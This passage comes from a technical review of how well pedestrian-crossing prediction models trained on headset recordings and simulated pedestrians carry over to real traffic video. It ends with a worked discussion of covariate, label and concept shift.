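In these recordings, people tended to move quickly when a car approached slowly and slowly when it approached fast, and they often used their arms to signal to it. The signalling may reflect the scenarios more than how pedestrians generally behave, since some scenarios required participants to seek a driver's help. The researchers gave images to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also process pictures, and had it describe what the pedestrians intended. Its descriptions are guesses from what is visible, like the answers of PIE's viewers, although here the researchers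 could have asked the participants.

The researchers tested their data on real recordings, but for pedestrian detection, which means locating people in the current image rather than forecasting what they will do. They trained a detector on 10,000 nuScenes images, then replaced 40% of these with PMR images and trained it again. On 2,000 real samples, average precision rose from 0.088 to 0.094, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average position error fell from 0.92 to 0.88 m, and the size error stayed at 0.318.

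Replacing images instead of adding them was a good choice, because it means the improvement can't come from having more data. The improvement is very small, though, and both detectors were poor. The experiment mainly concerns the visual gap, and it suggests that rendered pedestrians look enough like filmed ones to be useful in training a detector. It is no evidence about whether the volunteers behaved as they would on a street, because a detector doesn't have to predict when somebody will step off the kerb.

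Indoor walking provides a cleaner test of behaviour. For *LocoVR* (Takeyama, Liu and Sra, 2025), pairs of people in headsets walked to one goal after another through 131 virtual homes while physically in a 10 by 10 m room. The researchers trained models on these 7,071 paths and tested them on motion-capture recordings of two people walking around real furniture. For comparison, they trained the same models on two datasets of real walking.

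Models trained on virtual reality data predicted routes to a known goal more accurately than models trained on real walking. Takeyama and colleagues attribute this mainly to the quantity and variety of the data. One of the real datasets had only 187 usable paths, and the other had about 10,000 paths but covered only four similar rooms. A varied virtual dataset can therefore be more useful than a real one that covers few places, even for predicting how real people move.

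The models were trained only on headset data and then tested on real people, which is the zero-shot test that Kalatian and Farooq left for later. But the two settings were unusually alike, since people in both walked indoors to goals that the researchers had set. Unlike crossing in front of a car, walking around furniture also doesn't require anyone to judge speed or arrival time, the judgements that headsets distort most.

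### From Germany to Japan without leaving the headset

A model trained only on virtual reality data can still face a hard test if it has to predict people from somewhere else. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Each person crossed the same two-lane virtual street 60 times by walking in a 9 by 8 m space. Cars came from both sides at 30 km/h with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 s, and stopped only for people at a zebra crossing. Fifteen trials had a zebra crossing and 15 had none. In the other 30, one to three computer-controlled pedestrians also crossed, some in a risky 4 s gap and others in a safer 6.5 s gap.

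Participants in Japan were more cautious than those in Germany. Their median wait at streets without a zebra crossing was 12.7 s, compared with 9.5 s in Germany. The median accepted gap for people crossing alone was 6.5 s in both countries, but choices varied more in Germany. When the computer-controlled pedestrians took the risky gap, the median fell to 5.5 s in Germany but stayed the same in Japan.

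The models were trained on data from one country and tested on data from the other. No model in the table was tested on people from its training data. The gap and zebra results come from neural networks, and the path results come from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| What the model predicts | Tested in Germany: trained in Germany | Tested in Germany: trained in Japan | Tested in Japan: trained in Japan | Tested in Japan: trained in Germany |
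|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the accepted gap (average error) | 1.13 s | 1.10 s | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
| Use of the zebra crossing (share correct) | 93.7% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Path, from information before stepping out (average error) | 0.73 m | 0.79 m | 0.85 m | 1.01 m |
| Path, also using distances and speeds when stepping out (average error) | 0.43 m | 0.44 m | 0.47 m | 0.47 m |

For gap choice, a foreign model did about as well as a local one, and in Germany slightly better. This is only weak evidence that models transfer between countries, because they did not predict gaps very well. If accepted gaps are spread evenly between the published quartiles for people crossing alone, always guessing 6.5 s would miss by about 1.5 s in Germany and 1.25 s in Japan. A model that improves on that guess by only a few tenths of a second has learned little that is specific to either country,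 so it should lose little accuracy in the other.

The effect on predictions of zebra crossing use is clearer. In Japan, wrong predictions rose from 5.5% to 8.3% when the model was trained on German data. Path forecasts also got worse between countries when the model used only information from before the person stepped out. When it was also given the distances to the cars and the zebra crossing at that moment, the difference between countries almost disappeared. Culture seems to affect when and where pedestrians cross much more than how they walk once they have started.

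A single network trained on both countries' data predicted zebra crossing use correctly 95.2% of the time on average, compared with 94.1% for separate networks trained on each country's data. Developers who cannot record people in every country may therefore benefit from pooling the data they have.

The study tests transfer between populations inside virtual reality. Both groups saw the same street and cars through a headset, so comparing them would not reveal a distortion that affects everyone equally. A model trained in Saarbrücken could therefore do well in Tokyo and still be wrong about real streets in both cities. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues acknowledge that simulation may still differ from reality, and that some gap lengths are more common than others in real traffic.

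### The linked simulators at Leeds

The pedestrians at Leeds interacted with a human driver in a linked simulator, which brings the data closer to a real negotiation. In *Cross or Wait?*, Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues (2023) trained models on 1,279 encounters between 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians, with 40 encounters for almost every pair. They told both drivers and pedestrians to imagine they were in a hurry. The pedestrian started behind a bus stop, stepped forward at a tone, and saw a car 3 to 7 s away.

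The models used the time to arrival, the waiting time, the type of crossing, and both people's age, gender and personality scores to predict who would cross first. The personality scores measured appetite for risk and how much a person values others' welfare compared with their own. A neural network was right 90.2% of the time, against 85.8% for a simple statistical model.

Nearly all of this gain came from crossings without zebra markings, where accuracy rose from 80.2% to 88.9%. At zebra crossings, every model scored about 91%. The published scores imply that roughly nine in ten pedestrians crossed first there, so always predicting "cross" would have been about as accurate.

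The researchers divided the data by trial, so about 32 of each pair's 40 encounters went into training and the rest into testing. They left out the pair's identification number because a car on the road would not have it. But two ages, two genders and four personality scores identify 32 pairs almost as well as a number does. The network could therefore have used them to identify people from the training data, and the same problem could affect Kalatian and Farooq's validation errors. In the later data from Germany and Japan, dividing by person instead of by trial made little difference to the accuracy of gap predictions, but those models did not use personality scores.

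Neither version of the experiment tested the models on real crossings. A direct test is not possible because some of the models' inputs are questionnaire answers, which a car cannot collect from pedestrians it meets.

### Eye direction as an early sign

Two studies from 2026 use gaze direction, which headsets with eye trackers record easily. Both use data from the same experiment with automated shuttles in a shared space. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* analyses 537 usable trials. Adding both gaze direction and information about the situation reduced the error in predictions of pedestrians' paths 2 s ahead by 8.5%, to 21.9 cm. This reduction is close to the sum of the reductions from adding each alone, so the two seem to carry different information.

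The best forecasts with eye direction were only 2.4 mm more accurate than the best with head direction, and this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Eye direction helped most when the shuttle came from behind and to the side, at 45 degrees to the pedestrian's path, where forecasts were about 6 mm more accurate than with head direction. The researchers point out that a headset's narrow view makes people move their eyes less than normal, and they expect eye direction to have a larger advantage on the street.

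Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, used the first-person video that participants saw in the same experiment. They showed 2 s of it to several vision-language models (large networks trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture or film) and asked whether the person would cross or yield in the next second.

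Without further training, the best model was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for always answering "yield". These models had been trained mainly on web material or films of indoor activities, so this was also a zero-shot test, but of transfer to virtual reality rather than from it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. In one example, a model's reasoning identified the shuttle but described it as moving and already past, when it had stopped for the pedestrian.

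The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models with a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them:

new weights = old weights + B × A

Here B and A are thin matrices. For a block of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, matrices 8 numbers wide need 32,000 new values instead of 4 million, which suits a dataset of only 6,047 clips. The fine-tuned models reached 77.7% and 78.9%, compared with 72.7% for a smaller network trained only for this task. Adding gaze and the pedestrian's position and speed brought one model to about 83%.

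Part of that last gain may come from an easy prediction task. Li and colleagues labelled a clip "cross" if the person's speed stayed above a threshold for most of the next second. Someone already walking will usually still be walking a moment later, so current speed is a strong clue to the label. The combinations of extra inputs also scored about equally on the validation data and differed only on the test data, so the best one's lead may be partly due to chance.

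Li and colleagues also divided the data by person, so their accuracy figures are more trustworthy than those from Leeds. But they did not test their models on real recordings either, and they list tests on real first-person video as future work.

### Which inputs a real car could supply

A model that does well in a headset is useful to an automated vehicle only if the vehicle can measure the same inputs.

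| Study | Tested on | Could a car supply the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Mukoya and colleagues | real streets (forecasting) and virtual streets | yes: positions, directions and a map |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | real streets (detection only) and virtual streets | yes: camera images |
| Takeyama and colleagues | real walking indoors, without traffic | not designed for cars |
| Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues | virtual streets, people in another country | mostly, if the car has watched the pedestrian since they began to wait |
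| Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues | virtual streets, the same people | not personality scores |
| Shuttle experiment | virtual shared space, other people | head direction roughly, eye direction hardly |
| Li and colleagues | virtual shared space, other people | no: the video shows the pedestrian's own view |

Distance is the main obstacle to reading a pedestrian's eyes from a car. If 1 m spans 100 pixels at 10 m, the coloured part of an eye, about 12 mm wide, is little more than one pixel wide. At 40 m it is a third of a pixel wide. A camera with ten times the resolution would capture 12 pixels at 10 m but only 3 at 40 m, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than three seconds.

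Car cameras can give a coarser signal, such as whether a pedestrian seems to be looking at the car. A similar signal did not help in the shuttle experiment. When the model received only a label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle, its error at 2 s rose slightly, from 23.9 to 24.1 cm. The small gain from head direction would probably also shrink in a car, because the headset measured head direction far more precisely than the earlier camera systems, whose average error was about 20 degrees. Adding errors of that size to the headset's measurements would be an easy way to test this without any real crossings.

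Camera glasses can record people's real eye movements as they walk. *EgoCampus* (2025) collected 32 hours of video from 82 people who walked 25 outdoor routes on a university campus in glasses that recorded their view and their gaze. It used the recordings to predict where walkers look, not whether they cross. Comparing the recordings with gaze data from virtual reality could still show whether people in a headset look around as they do outdoors, which would help to settle how far the virtual data can be trusted. A car would benefit from such glasses only if pedestrians wore them and shared the data with it.

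## Do models trained on computer-generated pedestrians work on real video?

Recording people in headsets is slow because a volunteer has to walk every crossing, so many developers have a program move the pedestrians instead. A virtual camera on a simulated car films these figures, and the simulator labels every frame automatically, using its record of where each figure is and whether it is on the road. Much of this work uses CARLA, the simulator behind JaywalkerVR, and reports scores on PIE and JAAD. The usual task is crossing prediction, in which a network uses about half a second of video to predict whether a pedestrian will cross one or two seconds later.

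Simulated clips can differ from real ones in appearance and behaviour. The visual gap is the difference between rendered and camera images, such as flatter textures or cleaner light. The behavioural gap is the difference in how pedestrians act, and it is wider when a script, rather than a person in a headset, controls the pedestrian. A simulated pedestrian could look exactly like a filmed one and still step out when no real person would.

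### Synthetic clips, real clips or both

The simplest test is to train the same network on synthetic and real data and compare the results. Riaz, Wielgosz and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synthetic Data Generation Framework, Dataset, and Efficient Deep Model* with PedSynth, a set of 947 clips of about 20 s from some 400 places in CARLA's cities. It has about 398,000 labelled frames, roughly 100,000 more than PIE. AlphaPose, a pose-estimation program, finds the pedestrian's joints in each frame, and the network's input is only the movement of those joints. The network is only 27 KB and takes about 0.6 ms per prediction.

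Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that really were crossings, and recall is the share of real crossings that the network found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last row of the table is a yardstick that follows from the number of crossing and non-crossing frames in each test set.

| Training data | JAAD accuracy | JAAD F1 | PIE accuracy | PIE F1 |
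|---|---|---|---|---|
| real clips from the same dataset | 80.3% | 85.3 | 68.1% | 69.8 |
| PedSynth only | 78.6% | 85.5 | 62.7% | 74.0 |
| both | 86.2% | 86.0 | 70.5% | 79.1 |
| none: always answer "crossing" | 79.6% | 88.7 | 63.0% | 77.3 |

Riaz and colleagues prefer F1 to accuracy because crossing frames outnumber the others in both test sets, but with that imbalance a network can get a high F1 score by answering "crossing" too often. On JAAD, no network had a higher F1 score than always answering "crossing" would give. On PIE, the network trained only on PedSynth did no better than that either. The claim that PedSynth can replace real training data is therefore weak.

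The claim that synthetic data helps as a supplement to real video is stronger. On PIE, adding PedSynth raised F1 by about nine points, more than adding the other real dataset did. The JAAD figures deserve less weight because they cannot all describe the same test frames. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 43% of the frames show a crossing for the network trained on the combined data, but 85% for the network trained on PedSynth alone.

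A further experiment shows how the visual gap can arise even without images. CARLA can supply the exact position of every joint, but training on these positions instead of AlphaPose's estimates lowered F1 by about 10 points on JAAD and 6 on PIE. On real video the network's input contains AlphaPose's errors, and the network performs better if its training data contained similar errors.

### A teacher trained on virtual clips

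Distillation transfers what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Bai, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Virtual-to-Real Distillation for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction*, used it to carry knowledge from simulation to real video. They generated 4,667 CARLA clips with about 745,000 frames, called Virtual-PedCross-4667, in varied weather and light. The method has three steps:

1. Train a large "teacher" network on the virtual clips. It sees the whole frame, the area around the pedestrian, the movement of the pixels there and the coordinates of the box around the person.
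2. Show real clips from JAAD or PIE to the teacher, and give a small "student" network only the box coordinates from the same clips.
3. Adjust the student so that its answers and internal features move closer to the teacher's, and its answers also match the real labels.

The student learns more from the teacher's answer than a plain yes or no, because the answer includes a degree of confidence. A setting called the temperature, T, softens that confidence:

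probability of crossing = exp(z₁ ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z₁ ÷ T) + exp(z₂ ÷ T)]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the teacher's raw scores for crossing and not crossing. If they are 3 and 1, the probability of crossing is 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2, the value used in the study. The student trains on the softer probability, which reflects that the clip looked like a crossing but not an obvious one.

On JAAD, the best student reached 75% accuracy and an F1 of 0.52 without the teacher, and 86% and 0.77 with it. At least 2,100 of the 2,786 pedestrians in the full JAAD set do not cross, so if the test clips have a similar mix, the student without the teacher was no more accurate than always answering "not crossing". These scores are not comparable with those from the PedSynth study, which counts frames instead of pedestrians, and most of its frames show a crossing. On PIE, the student trained with the teacher reached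 89% accuracy. Its published F1 of 0.67 seems to be a mistake, since the published precision and recall give 0.79.

These gains show that distillation works, but they are weaker evidence that the virtual clips help. Bai and colleagues did not test a teacher trained on real clips, which might have helped the student as much. The pictures also added less to accuracy than one might expect. The student reached 85% accuracy with a teacher given only box coordinates, although the full teacher did much better on F1.

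### Three kinds of adaptation and a gate

Two years later, much the same group suggested in *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving* (Bai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) that each type of data needs its own method. They made 3,181 new clips, called S2R-PCP-3181. For every frame, CARLA also stored a depth image, which gives the distance to each point, and a semantic image, which labels each pixel as road, car, building and so on. PIE and JAAD have neither type of image.

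Box coordinates pass from a teacher to a student as before. For colour images the researchers use style transfer, which repaints real frames in the style of the simulated ones. The technique shifts the average and the spread of the real image's features to match those of the synthetic image:

new feature = (real feature − real average) × (synthetic spread ÷ real spread) + synthetic average

A clip filmed on a sunny Toronto afternoon can take on the light of a simulated rainy evening while the street and the pedestrian stay the same. The label stays valid, so the network can train on weather that PIE lacks.

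Depth and semantic images look least like camera images. For these, one network turns both simulated and camera images into features, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell which source the features came from. During training, the correction that would improve the discriminator reaches the first network with its sign reversed, which pushes that network towards features that are the same for both sources.

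A gate then combines the three sets of features, with weights that depend on the clip:

combined features = w₁ × positions + w₂ × restyled images + w₃ × matched images

At test time the network needs only real frames and boxes. The researchers tried the parts separately on PIE:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| real data, no transfer | 81% | 0.74 |
| style transfer only | 82% | 0.62 |
| feature matching only | 79% | 0.57 |
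| distillation of positions only | 88% | 0.80 |
| all three with the gate | 92% | 0.82 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from positions. Box coordinates have no texture or light, so the visual gap between synthetic and real video hardly affects them. The two image-based methods made F1 considerably worse when used alone and helped only in combination. The full network is four points more accurate than distilled positions, but it has nearly five times as many weights and runs at 30 frames a second instead of 126. Training on synthetic clips alone gave the worst results, and simply mixing them with PIE's clips lowered precision and F1.

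It is also unclear how much simulation has advanced the state of the art. In Bai and colleagues' 2024 comparison, a 2021 network called BiPed had 91% accuracy and an F1 of 0.85 on PIE, compared with an F1 of 0.82 for the gated network. BiPed used no synthetic data, though it learned to predict trajectories at the same time.

The researchers also tested their network on 50 videos of a car hitting a crossing pedestrian, together with 100 people who did not cross. Accuracy over all prediction times was 66%, about the same as always answering "not crossing", which would have been right for 100 of the 150 (67%). In 86% of the crash videos, the pedestrian appeared too suddenly for a prediction one or two seconds ahead, so the researchers had to shorten the interval. The test was small, but the poor result matters because dangerous encounters are the main reason for generating pedestrians by computer.

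### The same scene in many kinds of weather

Domain randomisation is another way to address the visual gap. It leaves the simulated images unrealistic but varies them so much that a network cannot rely on their appearance. Most crossing predictors have two stages. One set of networks extracts the pedestrian's pose and a semantic map from the image, and a second network uses these to predict whether the person will cross. An error in the first stage, such as a misplaced knee, carries over to the second. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) applied domain randomisation to the first stage in *Enriched Pedestrian Crossing Prediction Using Carla Synthetic Data*.

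The researchers built 36 crossing scenes at different locations, with 48 different figures, and rendered each scene at noon, at sunset and at night in several kinds of weather. The pose and the road layout stay the same in every version, so the correct answer does too. Training minimises the average error over all conditions θ:

average over θ of error(network(image under θ), label)

A network that used shadows or wet reflections to find a knee would do well in some versions and badly in others. The average error is lowest for a network that relies on the shape of the body and the street, which is the same in every version.

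The pose network RTMPose scored 90.1 on synthetic images after training on them, but only 56.4 on real photographs. Further training on real photographs raised its score on them to 80.3, compared with 75.3 for real training alone. This was by far the largest gain among the six networks. On the usual real benchmarks, three of the six did slightly worse with both kinds of training than with real training alone, which contradicts the paper's statement that all of them improved. All six did improve, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, on FU-PIP, a set of Waymo recordings that includes night, rain and fog.

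The effect on crossing prediction is smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports accuracy gains of 3.2%, 4.2% and 6.3%, to 87.6% on JAAD, 92.2% on PIE and 73.6% on FU-PIP. PIP-Net, the network with these final scores, improved by 2.8, 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points, or 3.3%, 0.5% and 0.5% in relative terms. No network in the detailed results gained as much as 4.2 on PIE or 6.3 on FU-PIP by either calculation. The average gains across the six predictors are 1.9 points on JAAD, 1.3 on PIE and 1.8 on FU-PIP.

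PIP-Net's half-point gain on PIE is about two of the 358 test pedestrians, so it could easily be chance. But all six predictors improved on all three datasets, which chance would rarely produce. The cause is less certain because Azarmi and colleagues replaced the predictors' original pose and semantic inputs with those from two strong networks, RTMPose and InternImage, and some of the gain may come from these better networks rather than the synthetic training. Running the same networks without the synthetic training would have separated the two effects. The researchers add that extra synthetic frames in fixed weather did not help, which supports randomisation, although their tables omit that comparison.

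### What the scripts leave out

These methods all change how the network handles appearance, but not what the figures do. In the randomised scenes, each figure waits for a random time of up to 4 s, then walks or runs along a list of points across the road, whatever the approaching car is doing. Azarmi and colleagues acknowledge that their figures lack human intentions. They use them only to train the first stage, which looks at single frames, and train the crossing predictor on real video. This is sensible, but it means that the simulation provides no information about how people decide to cross.

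A predictor trained directly on such figures would even learn, wrongly, to ignore the car. If the waiting time is random, the car's distance and speed don't help predict when a figure will set off, but on a real street they are among the most important clues.

Bai and colleagues state that CARLA has no model of pedestrian behaviour, but argue that the simulated pedestrians are still useful because their positions and directions of movement resemble those in PIE. Seen from a car, almost anyone who crosses moves sideways through the picture. A network can learn this geometry from scripted movement, which probably explains why box coordinates transferred so well. Geometry is most useful once a person has begun to move towards the road. It is little help in predicting whether someone standing at the kerb will accept a 4 s gap, and a rise of a few points on PIE does not show whether a network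 has learned to predict that.

Recordings of people in headsets have an advantage over scripted pedestrians here because the people respond to the traffic, although their behaviour is somewhat distorted.

### Scripts with more rules

One way to make simulated pedestrians behave more like people is to write better rules for them. Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña (2026), in *ARCANE-PedSynth*, extended the software behind PedSynth, whose clips had a single pedestrian and a stationary camera car. CARLA's own pedestrians mostly stay on the pavement, and only 9% of them cross. In the new software, each pedestrian switches between 12 states, such as checking traffic, hesitating, pausing halfway and retreating. Each also belongs to one of five types based on observational studies, ranging from an elderly person who walks at 0.6 to 1.0 m/s to a young person who walks at up to 2 m/s and hesitates only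 briefly. Their example dataset, PedSynth++, has 533 clips with 3,426 pedestrians, 62.5% of whom cross.

A figure may start to cross only if the nearest vehicle in time satisfies this rule:

time to arrival > personal threshold + safety buffer + road width ÷ walking speed

The threshold lies between 3 and 6 s and the buffer between 0.5 and 1 s. A figure walking at 1.4 m/s needs 5 s to cross a 7 m road, so with the smallest threshold and buffer added it requires a gap of at least 8.5 s. That is very cautious compared with the critical gap of 5.12 s among pedestrians filmed on a two-lane street in Virginia. Other rules make the figures less cautious. A figure that has passed its check steps out once the filming car is 10 to 40 m away, which at 50 km/h is 0.7 to 2.9 s from arrival, and one that has waited too long may dash across. The resulting behaviour is varied and includes many close encounters,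 but nothing ensures that each kind is as common as on a real street.

Riaz and colleagues trained a crossing predictor on clips from two simulated towns and tested it in a third. It reached an F1 of 89, compared with about 75 for always answering "crossing", since roughly 60% of the test cases were crossings. They note that this shows only that a network can learn the annotations, not that it would work on real streets. They did not check the simulated pedestrians' behaviour against real recordings.

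### Real movements, scripted decisions

For *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) took pedestrians' movements from real people. From about 30,000 recordings of everyday human motion, they kept 4,730 that would suit a street and transferred them to CARLA's figures, which therefore sway, turn and gesture as people do. The figures' decisions are still scripted. Each figure stands idle until the car comes near or the scenario triggers it, then plays a recorded movement, such as a crossing or an abandoned attempt to cross.

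On HABIT, a test for driving software, three programs that have almost no collisions on CARLA's standard test had 5.2 to 7.4 collisions per kilometre. One of them, InterFuser, also braked for people who were not going to cross, and 64% of its braking was unnecessary when every pedestrian stood still. When all the pedestrians came from the left, it kept predicting that they would walk towards the left, apparently because its training data contained few people crossing towards the right.

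Ramesh and colleagues call the difference between simulated and real pedestrians a "behavioral gap", and their results show that software can adapt too closely to simple scripts. The collision rates are weaker evidence about real streets, because HABIT's figures change course to avoid walls and parked cars but not moving vehicles, whereas most people would stop or run. The main experiments compare driving programs inside the simulator and do not test whether the figures cross when real pedestrians would.

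### A pedestrian that learns to cross

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated pedestrian human limitations and let it learn by trial and error, instead of writing rules for each situation. The idea comes from the theory behind the earlier work on bounded optimal decisions, that people do as well as they can with imprecise senses.

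The pedestrian notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and only within 70 m. It receives noisy estimates of their distance, and a filter turns these into estimates of speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 s it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement takes effect after a delay of about 0.35 s. During training it collects points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
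| reaching the other side | +40 |
| being hit | −120 |
| each 0.1 s that passes | −0.02 |
| coming within 3 m of a vehicle | −3 |
| running | −0.5 |
| stepping back | −0.1 |

The pedestrian also receives a small reward for progress across the road. The penalty for being hit equals the penalty for ten minutes of waiting, which gives the pedestrian a strong reason to be careful. The pedestrian was trained on many different crossings among 35 to 45 vehicles with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. The researchers switched off the behavior that makes vehicles give way to pedestrians.

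The trained model reproduced the direction of ten effects found in earlier studies of pedestrians. For example, its simulated pedestrians hesitated more in dense traffic, accepted shorter gaps after a long wait, and took a gap of the same duration more often when the car was faster. They sometimes turned back after starting, and on wide roads they crossed in stages when traffic was heavy. Nobody wrote these behaviours into the model as rules, so they are better evidence for the theory than the same behaviours would be in a scripted model.

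The points may still produce some of these effects for the wrong reason. Each attempt ends after 60 s, and the model receives the elapsed time as an input. A simulated pedestrian about to lose its chance of 40 points has a reason to accept a shorter gap, which would look like impatience. Real pedestrians have no such deadline. Running the model with a much longer limit would show whether the effect remains.

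Of the three attempts, this work has the closest link to human data. Wang, Ebel and colleagues compared the model's gap acceptance and reactions to braking cars with measurements from an earlier controlled experiment. The trends matched, but the model set off at different times from the people, partly because the simulated cars and starting positions differed. In the terms used for headsets, the model has some relative validity but no demonstrated absolute validity. The human data came from a laboratory-style task, not ordinary streets. The model's remaining tests, including a comparison with CARLA's own pedestrians and a move to a new simulated map, all took place in CARLA.

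The model learned in fixed weather and light, whereas the randomisation study varied both. Researchers could combine the two approaches by filming the learned pedestrians under randomised weather, training a crossing predictor on the clips and testing it on PIE without further training. If it did better than a predictor trained on scripted figures filmed in the same way, the improvement would have to come from the pedestrians' behaviour, because the pictures would be equally artificial.

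## Under what conditions does a model trained on simulated behaviour generalise?

A model trained on simulated pedestrians may do badly on real video because real streets present different situations, because real people act differently in the same situation, or because the camera records the same action in a form absent from the training data. The model's score does not show which of these differences are responsible. Statisticians call such differences between training data and later data "dataset shift". Distinguishing the kinds of shift helps because some need almost no real data to correct, while a change in behaviour can need a great deal.

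### What can change between a simulator and a street

Let x stand for everything the model receives about a situation, such as the gap, the speed of the car and the width of the lane. Let y be the outcome, crossing or waiting. A data source then has a joint probability that splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

p(x) is the mix of situations, p(y | x) is how often people cross in a given situation, p(y) is how often they cross overall, and p(x | y) is the mix of inputs the model receives for crossers and for non-crossers.

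The mix of situations always differs to some extent. The Toronto simulator sent up to 1,100 vehicles an hour along each lane in snow and darkness, while PIE's car filmed only by day and in dry weather. If people behave alike in like situations, the difference is a covariate shift. The usual correction, which *JAWS* (2022) describes, gives each training example a weight:

weight(x) = p(x) on the street ÷ p(x) in the simulator

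Suppose a simulator offers gaps of 2, 4 and 6 s equally often, while a street offers them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. In both places people accept 5% of the 2 s gaps, 60% of the 4 s gaps and 95% of the 6 s gaps. They accept 53% of all gaps in the simulator and only 30.5% on the street, although nobody behaves differently. Weighting the simulator decisions by 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3 for the three gap lengths gives the street figure. This reduces precision, since 1,000 weighted decisions carry about as much information as 725 unweighted ones. Researchers can calculate the weights by counting the gaps of each length on the street, without knowing who crossed.

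Reweighting simulated data cannot correct for situations that never occur in the simulator, because the formula would divide by zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adds that where the inputs of two sources do not overlap, the usual measure of the difference in p(y | x) is not well defined. Behaviour can therefore be compared only in situations that both sources contain.

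The share of crossings differs too. Every trial in Toronto was meant to end in a crossing, whereas only 512 of PIE's 1,842 pedestrians crossed in front of the car. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) covers the case where p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. In its motivating example, an epidemic changes how many people are ill but not the symptoms the illness causes.

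Their method needs only the model's answers on unlabelled data. Suppose a model flags 80% of crossers and 20% of non-crossers in held-out virtual data, and flags 35% of the people in street video. If q is the true share of crossers on the street, then:

0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.35

This gives q = 0.25. The estimate works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as it flags crossers and non-crossers at different rates. If half of the training examples were crossings, the odds of crossing were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 3 on the street, so the odds of each prediction should be divided by three. A prediction of 60% (1.5 to 1) becomes 33% (0.5 to 1).

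The right correction for a shift between simulated and real data depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or result from it. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that methods for covariate shift are appropriate when the inputs cause the outcome. A long gap in traffic causes people to cross, but a quick turn of the head is a sign that the person has already decided. Most crossing predictors use both kinds of input. The same paper shows that when inputs and outcomes shift together, unlabelled data are not enough to identify the shift without further assumptions.

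A change in p(y | x), which statisticians call concept shift, means that people behave differently in the same situation. The test-track experiment by Schneider and colleagues isolates this well, because people on the track and in the headset faced the same set of gaps and speeds, yet the headset users accepted fewer gaps. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which studies how to estimate the share of each class in new data, calls concept shift the hardest type of dataset shift, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in how outcomes depend on inputs.

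Concept shift can arise even if headset users and people on the street would behave the same way under the same pressures. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) points out that the link between image and label is fairly stable because people label pictures consistently, while the link in tabular data often changes because important variables are missing. Finding a pedestrian in a picture therefore involves a stable link, but predicting whether someone will take a 4 s gap is closer to the tabular case, because it depends on how hurried the person is, which neither a headset log nor a video records. If commuters are in more of a hurry than volunteers, p(y | x) will differ between the two groups for the same recorded x.

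Some concept shift comes from how researchers program the traffic. In the Toronto simulator, a car brakes after the participant has stepped into the road. On a real street, the driver may slow first and the pedestrian may cross because the car is slowing, as the woman with the phone in JAAD seems to have done. A model that uses car speed would learn a different rule from each source.

Finally, the sources may measure x differently. The Toronto network took inputs in metres, while PIE supplies pixels. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) addresses milder versions of this problem, such as brighter or blurrier images. It first retrains only the early layers of a network, which extract simple features such as edges, and then unlocks the later layers one block at a time, because retraining everything at once would needlessly destroy what the later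 layers have learned. For a model trained on headset recordings, the equivalent would be to retrain how it processes camera input while keeping what it has learned about crossing. In related work, Bai and colleagues found that box positions transferred well from CARLA to PIE but images transferred badly. However, retraining cannot recover inputs that the camera never recorded, such as the distances missing from PIE.

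| What differs | Example | Real data needed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| mix of situations, p(x) | busier streets in the simulator | gaps, speeds and lane widths, without outcomes |
| share of crossings, p(y) | nearly everyone crosses in the headset | the model's answers on unlabelled video |
| measurement of x | metres in the log, pixels in the video | unlabelled video, if the information is there at all |
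| behaviour, p(y \| x) | headset users refuse more gaps | real people's decisions in the same situations |

### How far a single correction goes

The cheapest way to correct behaviour is to add one number to every prediction. The published figures of Schneider and colleagues allow a rough test of that idea. They express the difference between headset and track in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of accepting a gap:

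log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means about 95%. Negative values mirror these, so −1 means 27%. The scale suits corrections because adding a number to the log-odds never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%.

The first two rows of the table give the estimated difference between headset and track for small, medium and large gaps. The last two give the difference that remains after adding 2.1, the correction for a medium gap at 30 km/h.

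| | 1.6 s gap | 3.0 s gap | 4.4 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, headset minus track | −1.1 | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| 50 km/h, headset minus track | −1.1 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| 30 km/h, after adding 2.1 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 50 km/h, after adding 2.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

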